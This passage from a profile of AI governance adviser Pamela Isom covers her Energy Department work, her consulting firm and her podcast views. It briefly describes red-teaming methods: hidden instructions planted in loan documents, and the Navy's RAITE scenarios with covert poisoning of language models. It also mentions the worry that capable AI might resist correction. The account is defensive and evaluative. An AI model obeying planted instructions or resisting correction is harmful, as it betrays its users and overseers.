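Two officials who outranked Isom chaired the council, according to its membership list, although MeriTalk reported when she left that she had led it. Isom had a seat, and her office prepared and administered the council's work, which can be an influential job because it usually involves drafting the agenda and the papers. Her own account fits the list better than MeriTalk's does. She said that her strategy team handled the council's "operationalization and administration". The launch report mentions no authority outside the Energy Department, although MeriTalk also wrote that the council would hold other federal agencies to account for their use of algorithms.

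The council was smaller than the one Isom had planned. In her 2021 programme plan, she proposed members from every part of the department with a stake in AI. They would have authority to decide for their offices and would act as "AI translators" between business and technical staff. With five senior officials, the council could presumably reach decisions more easily, but it had no seat for the chief information officer, whose staff ran much of the department's IT, or for the national laboratories, where much of the AI research took place.

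### What became of the playbook, the council and AITO

There appears to be no public audit of the playbook, no count of its users and no published case of a project that changed because of it. Government Executive's *Inside the Department of Energy's AI Risk Management Playbook* (2022) introduces a podcast episode about it, but two technology companies sponsored the series and one of them supplied the guest. Stanford's commentary recommended the playbook to lawyers to help them decide which risks to examine first in AI deals, but did not report anyone using it.

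By late 2023 the department expected to release a "second playbook" soon, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Energy Leaders Eye Next Phase of AI*, though it isn't clear that this was a successor to Isom's. The department published a guide to generative AI in 2024. In its October 2025 compliance plan, it promised to keep incorporating principles from NIST's playbook and did not mention its own. NIST's work apparently now served the purpose for which Isom's staff had designed their catalogue.

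The same plan names an AI Governance Board as the department's main forum for coordinating AI. The deputy secretary chairs it and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members include officials responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, privacy and civil rights, so it is closer to the broad council of Isom's 2021 plan than to the five-member one she served on. The board has to meet only once a year. The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies has replaced AITO as its secretariat.

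None of this solved the problem that AITO was created to solve. The Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) said that the department should establish a comprehensive framework to govern AI. It also called for a data catalogue with shared terms, MeriTalk reported. Isom had left three years earlier, so this reflects more on the department than on her, but it means the arrangements she helped set up had not grown into a lasting system. The department has kept one practice from her time, reporting an inventory of its AI uses every year since 2021.

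AITO turned from governance to building AI for science. By late 2025, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* web page gave the office's mission as establishing a "Scientific Superintelligence Lab". The new team planned to combine data from the 17 national laboratories, train open-source models on it and explore a "self-driving" laboratory to generate new data. The mission statement does not mention risk or trustworthiness. The page looked unfinished, with contact details for "The Office of Placeholder".

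In 2026 the department's main AI effort was the Genesis Mission, a research programme under Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The White House has asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to support the programme, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. It is unclear whether AITO would continue alongside the new office.

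## IsAdvice & Consulting and her public work since 2022

### The firm

Isom founded IsAdvice & Consulting after leaving the Energy Department in September 2022, though her biographies do not say when she founded it. The firm is in Dumfries, Virginia, and is federally certified as a women-owned small business, which lets it compete for contracts that agencies reserve for such firms. *ISADVICE & CONSULTING LLC*, an entry in the GovCon in Box contractor directory, lists the firm's services as AI and cybersecurity governance, workforce development, strategic advice, and confidential coaching and training. An earlier biography says Isom advises companies that sell to businesses and companies that sell to consumers. Neither that biography nor her current one names a commercial client, and there appears to be no public account of how a client used her advice.

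The firm also does technical work. Its lead AI engineer, Brandon Lozano, has worked there since about the end of 2024, writing proposals and designing systems. He described his job in *Brandon Lozano and Pamela Isom*, a 2026 episode of Isom's podcast, *AI or Not*.

### Governance advice and red teaming in practice

An adviser on AI governance usually starts by finding out what AI a client has. If a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, the adviser asks who is responsible for the system, what data it was trained on, which decisions it may make without a person and who can switch it off. The adviser then helps the bank write rules, train its staff and decide what records to keep.

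Mushahwar and Wagner (2026), in *AI Governance Is Not Policy. It Is Infrastructure*, a note for the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, suggest testing such work by asking whether the organisation could explain to a regulator how a specific AI system produced a decision. They think most organisations would struggle because they have policies but lack reliable evidence. A policy that requires records is of little use if the software does not save them. To explain a loan decision, for example, a bank would need to know which version of the model it used, what information the model received, what it recommended and who approved the loan.

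This is a serious objection to governance advice that stops at documents. It is unclear how far IsAdvice goes beyond documents for its clients, but Isom described how she prepared her own firm's privacy statement in AI or Not's *Sarah Sullivan and Pamela Isom*. She checked Virginia law, asked an AI tool to find legislation she might have missed, and then took the statement to her legal team. That order is sensible because the lawyers could catch the tool's mistakes before the statement took effect.

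Red teaming looks for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines it as a third-party safety and security evaluation that is one part of a wider testing process. The red team first agrees with the owner on what it may attack and how much it may know about the system. In a "white box" test it can inspect the model itself, and in a "black box" test it can only send inputs and watch the outputs. To test a bank's loan system, for example, the team might hide instructions in an applicant's documents and see whether the system follows them. The team reports what worked, the owner makes repairs, and the team tries again. If an attack fails, the system may still have weaknesses the team did not find.

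### The Navy's test event

The Navy selected Isom's company in 2025 for its Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE), an annual exercise in attacking and defending AI systems. According to her American Security Project biography, she contributed to red and purple teams.

The Crane division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, a Navy laboratory in Indiana, runs the event. *NSWC Crane looks to expand its AI efforts through annual RAITE event* (Gray, 2024) describes a blue team that supplies a working system, a red team that attacks it by cyber or physical means, and a purple team that observes and provides measurements afterwards. (Elsewhere in cybersecurity, "purple team" often means attackers and defenders working together.) The first event, in 2023, tested only computer vision. The second added air, ground and water vehicles, and critical infrastructure.

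NSWC Crane's *Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE) 2025* (2025) proposed six scenarios:

| Scenario | Blue team | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-aware sensors | Tracks vehicles by camera and radar, and alerts a human if a sensor comes under attack | Disrupts the tracking |
| Autonomous search | Sends drones or ground vehicles to find an object | Disrupts the search |
| Data poisoning | Supplies a vision or language model, then runs the altered version | Corrupts the model, openly or covertly |
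| Language models | Runs a model on a set of prescribed prompts or actions | Degrades the model or its operator's confidence in it |
| Live video | Tracks people through a building with security cameras | Disrupts the tracking by physical or digital means |
| Critical infrastructure | Defends industrial controls, cameras and a computer network | Gets in unseen, then covertly disrupts the controls |

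The third scenario uses the kind of attack that Isom's office had illustrated with mislabelled aeroplanes. The blue team puts its model in a shared folder, and the red team downloads it, tampers with it and uploads it again. During the event the blue team runs both clean and poisoned data sets so observers can compare them. The sixth scenario is closest to her 2019 article on the power grid. Its red team first tries to become a "sleeper cell" that can see the industrial controls without touching them, and attacks later.

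Isom's biography does not say which scenarios she worked on. The rules let an organisation join any number of scenarios and teams, so it could attack in one scenario and measure in another without grading its own attacks.

Selection for the event was not a contract, and the Navy did not reimburse participants. Applicants submitted at most five pages or slides. The Navy chose more than 50 organisations, according to Intelligence Community News' *Greystones Group to join RAITE 2025*. It evidently thought her firm had something to contribute, but there appear to be no published results from the 2025 event to judge that contribution by.

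### The microgrid project

Isom also leads the research, as principal investigator, on an AI and microgrid project that the Department of Energy supports. A microgrid is a local set of generators, batteries and electricity users that can run either with the main grid or on its own. For example, a hospital with solar panels, a battery and a gas generator might normally buy some of its power from a utility. If a storm cuts the line, a controller disconnects the hospital from the grid and matches demand to the power available on site, turning off the laundry before the operating theatres if there isn't enough for both.

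Her biography calls the project an "AI-powered microgrids" effort. Lozano described what is probably the same project, his main one at the firm, as work on a database to help people adopt microgrids faster. His account is about planning, although the biography's wording could suggest that AI will run such a controller. Planners' information is scattered among organisations that do not share it, and some of it exists only in handwritten documents. The people his team interviewed told him that planning depended on paid consultants or on whatever one familiar piece of software could do. He argued that planners would be more willing to invest if they could compare more designs at a lower cost.

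This is plausible, and it continues Isom's work at the Energy Department on combining scattered data. But better data would not remove other obstacles, such as the price of batteries or the time utilities take to approve a connection. Software that reads handwriting can also make mistakes, and a misread figure for a hospital's peak demand could lead the hospital to buy too small a battery. Lozano withheld details for research security reasons. There appears to be no public record of the award's amount, dates or results.

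### Teaching, certification and advisory roles

Isom teaches leaders how to set up AI strategy and governance programmes at the training centres of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. She is a certified auditor with ForHumanity, an organisation that writes audit criteria for AI and other automated systems. The certificate is evidence that she was trained, but not that she has carried out any particular audit. She also advises government executives through the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the federal government. In 2025 she joined the advisory board of Germanna Community College.

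### The podcast and her change of emphasis

Isom's podcast, AI or Not, began in about 2024 and had 65 episodes by August 2026. Her guests have included a supercomputer specialist and a retired IBM Fellow who was developing a way to detect brain injuries in newborns. She usually ends by asking her guest for words of wisdom or a call to action. Isom is a friendly interviewer, so she tends to give her own views in short remarks between her guests' longer answers, and she seldom has to defend them against a determined critic.

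In government, Isom spoke mainly to agencies about monitoring models and using representative data, but on the podcast she often speaks to individuals about chatbots, personal data and the permissions they give software. Her earlier biography stresses equity, sustainability and corporate responsibility, while the current one stresses compliance, privacy, data integrity and security testing. The difference may partly reflect the audience, since the American Security Project is a national security think tank. She has not dropped the older themes, and in 2025 she spoke of equipping young people in every community to work with AI.

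### Generative AI and human control

Isom thinks people should treat generative AI as an ally that speeds up their work, as long as they check what it produces. "Just don't forget to stay in control," she told listeners in early 2025. She gave the example of a woman who said she had married an AI-powered hologram. Isom liked that the hologram did what the woman wanted, because the human was still in charge, but worried that people might be confusing companionship with entertainment.

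People can feel in control of an AI system when they are not. An AI companion that does everything its owner asks may still make the owner lonelier or more dependent. Isom has experienced a milder version of this problem. She once asked an AI tool to help her emphasise a point in a sentence, and it stored her interest in that point and kept bringing it up in unrelated conversations. She now has to watch for this whenever she uses the tool to brainstorm. Her solution is to keep checking, which works for an expert reviewing her own subject but less well for someone who turned to the tool because the subject was new to them.

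These remarks concern users who hand over too much of their judgement. They do not address the larger worry among AI safety researchers, that a very capable system might pursue its own aims and resist correction. Telling people to stay in charge would not be enough in that case.

### Permissions for AI agents

Her advice is more specific on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. She compared an agent to a human delegate, saying that even a trusted one should not receive all of a person's permissions. An agent that books travel, for instance, may need to see a calendar and spend up to a fixed amount, but not to read every email. Isom also wanted people to ask who controls their data and whether they can share it.

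The comparison is imperfect because a human assistant usually knows which systems to leave alone without being told, and an agent may not. Isom raised this problem in the notes she published with an April 2026 episode of *AI or Not*, whose guest was James Imanian, a cybersecurity executive. The notes include questions about what identity an agent should have, what access is appropriate and what the company should log. If an agent has its own identity instead of using an employee's password, the company can tell which of them opened a file and can cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

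These are the kind of technical controls Mushahwar and Wagner want, so they partly answer the complaint that governance is only paperwork. The notes also warn against waiting for perfect standards. However, logs record actions only after they happen, and people cannot read them quickly enough to supervise large numbers of agents that call on one another. Limiting what an agent can access is therefore the more important part of her advice.

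### Ethics and regulation

Isom believes every company should have ethical rules, whatever it calls them, and that these should be "applicable to the machines as well as to the people". One objection is that a company that writes its own rules can relax them when following them becomes expensive.

Law could prevent that, but Isom has asked about regulation more than she has argued for any particular rule. In *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, an AI or Not episode recorded in early 2025, Cyphert, a law professor, argued that if Congress passes no AI law, regulating AI will fall to copyright, antitrust, privacy and injury law, none of which covers everything society cares about. Isom asked what the law offered but did not propose a rule. Her own concern was copyright. She sings and had thought of asking AI to compose music for her, but was reluctant to trust it with her ideas.

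### Competition, cost and infrastructure

The technology analyst Christopher Richardson made the sharpest challenge to Isom's views in AI or Not's *Christopher Richardson and Pamela Isom* (2025). He argued that the AI industry was a bubble, because companies would stop paying for systems they could not trust with important work. Agents would make this worse, since each one could add errors to the work of the last. He put the error rate of most language models at 25% to 30%. At 25%, a chain of five agents would get every step right only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

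That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing catches them. Agents can now test and correct much of their own work, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his objection is weaker than it was in 2025. Isom had doubts too. She quoted a forecast, which she had not verified, that the AI market would grow from $371.7 billion in 2025 to $2.4 trillion in 2032, or about 30% a year, and said she didn't see it happening. She told Richardson that "we have to do it in order to stay competitive as a society", and that the task was to work out how. She wanted better testing and a clearer measure of trustworthiness, because it was uncertain whether the word meant fewer false answers, protection from manipulation or something else.

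Competitiveness alone is a weak reason to spend money on something that does not work. Isom partly agreed, saying that a real advantage would come from lasting innovations, not "a bunch of models". She pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model performed well with less computing power. "If they can figure it out, we can figure it out," she said. Earlier that year she had been more suspicious of DeepSeek, telling Daumé and Cyphert that people should consider more than the price of a cheap model, including what happens to their data. The two positions are compatible, since American companies could copy DeepSeek's efficiency without sending anyone's data to China. But she probably underestimated the engineering when she said it had not taken a rocket scientist.

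She also worried about AI's use of energy and, even more, water. In her answer to Richardson, she called for cheaper chips that do not overheat and was confident that research would provide them, but she did not say what should happen to data centres in dry places in the meantime.

Her interest in critical infrastructure now extends to broadband. With Sarah Sullivan, a telecommunications engineer, she works on a Broadband Council that tests internet service in places where it looks adequate on paper. In one community, Sullivan reported, nine out of ten locations fell short of the standard of 100 megabits per second for downloads and 20 for uploads. More than half had upload delays above 100 milliseconds, enough to disrupt a video call with a doctor. Isom added that emergency crews and users of AI tools depend on the same connections. The tests covered a small sample and were meant to check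 whether measurements matched residents' complaints, so they do not show how common the problem is elsewhere. Isom wants every community to run them.
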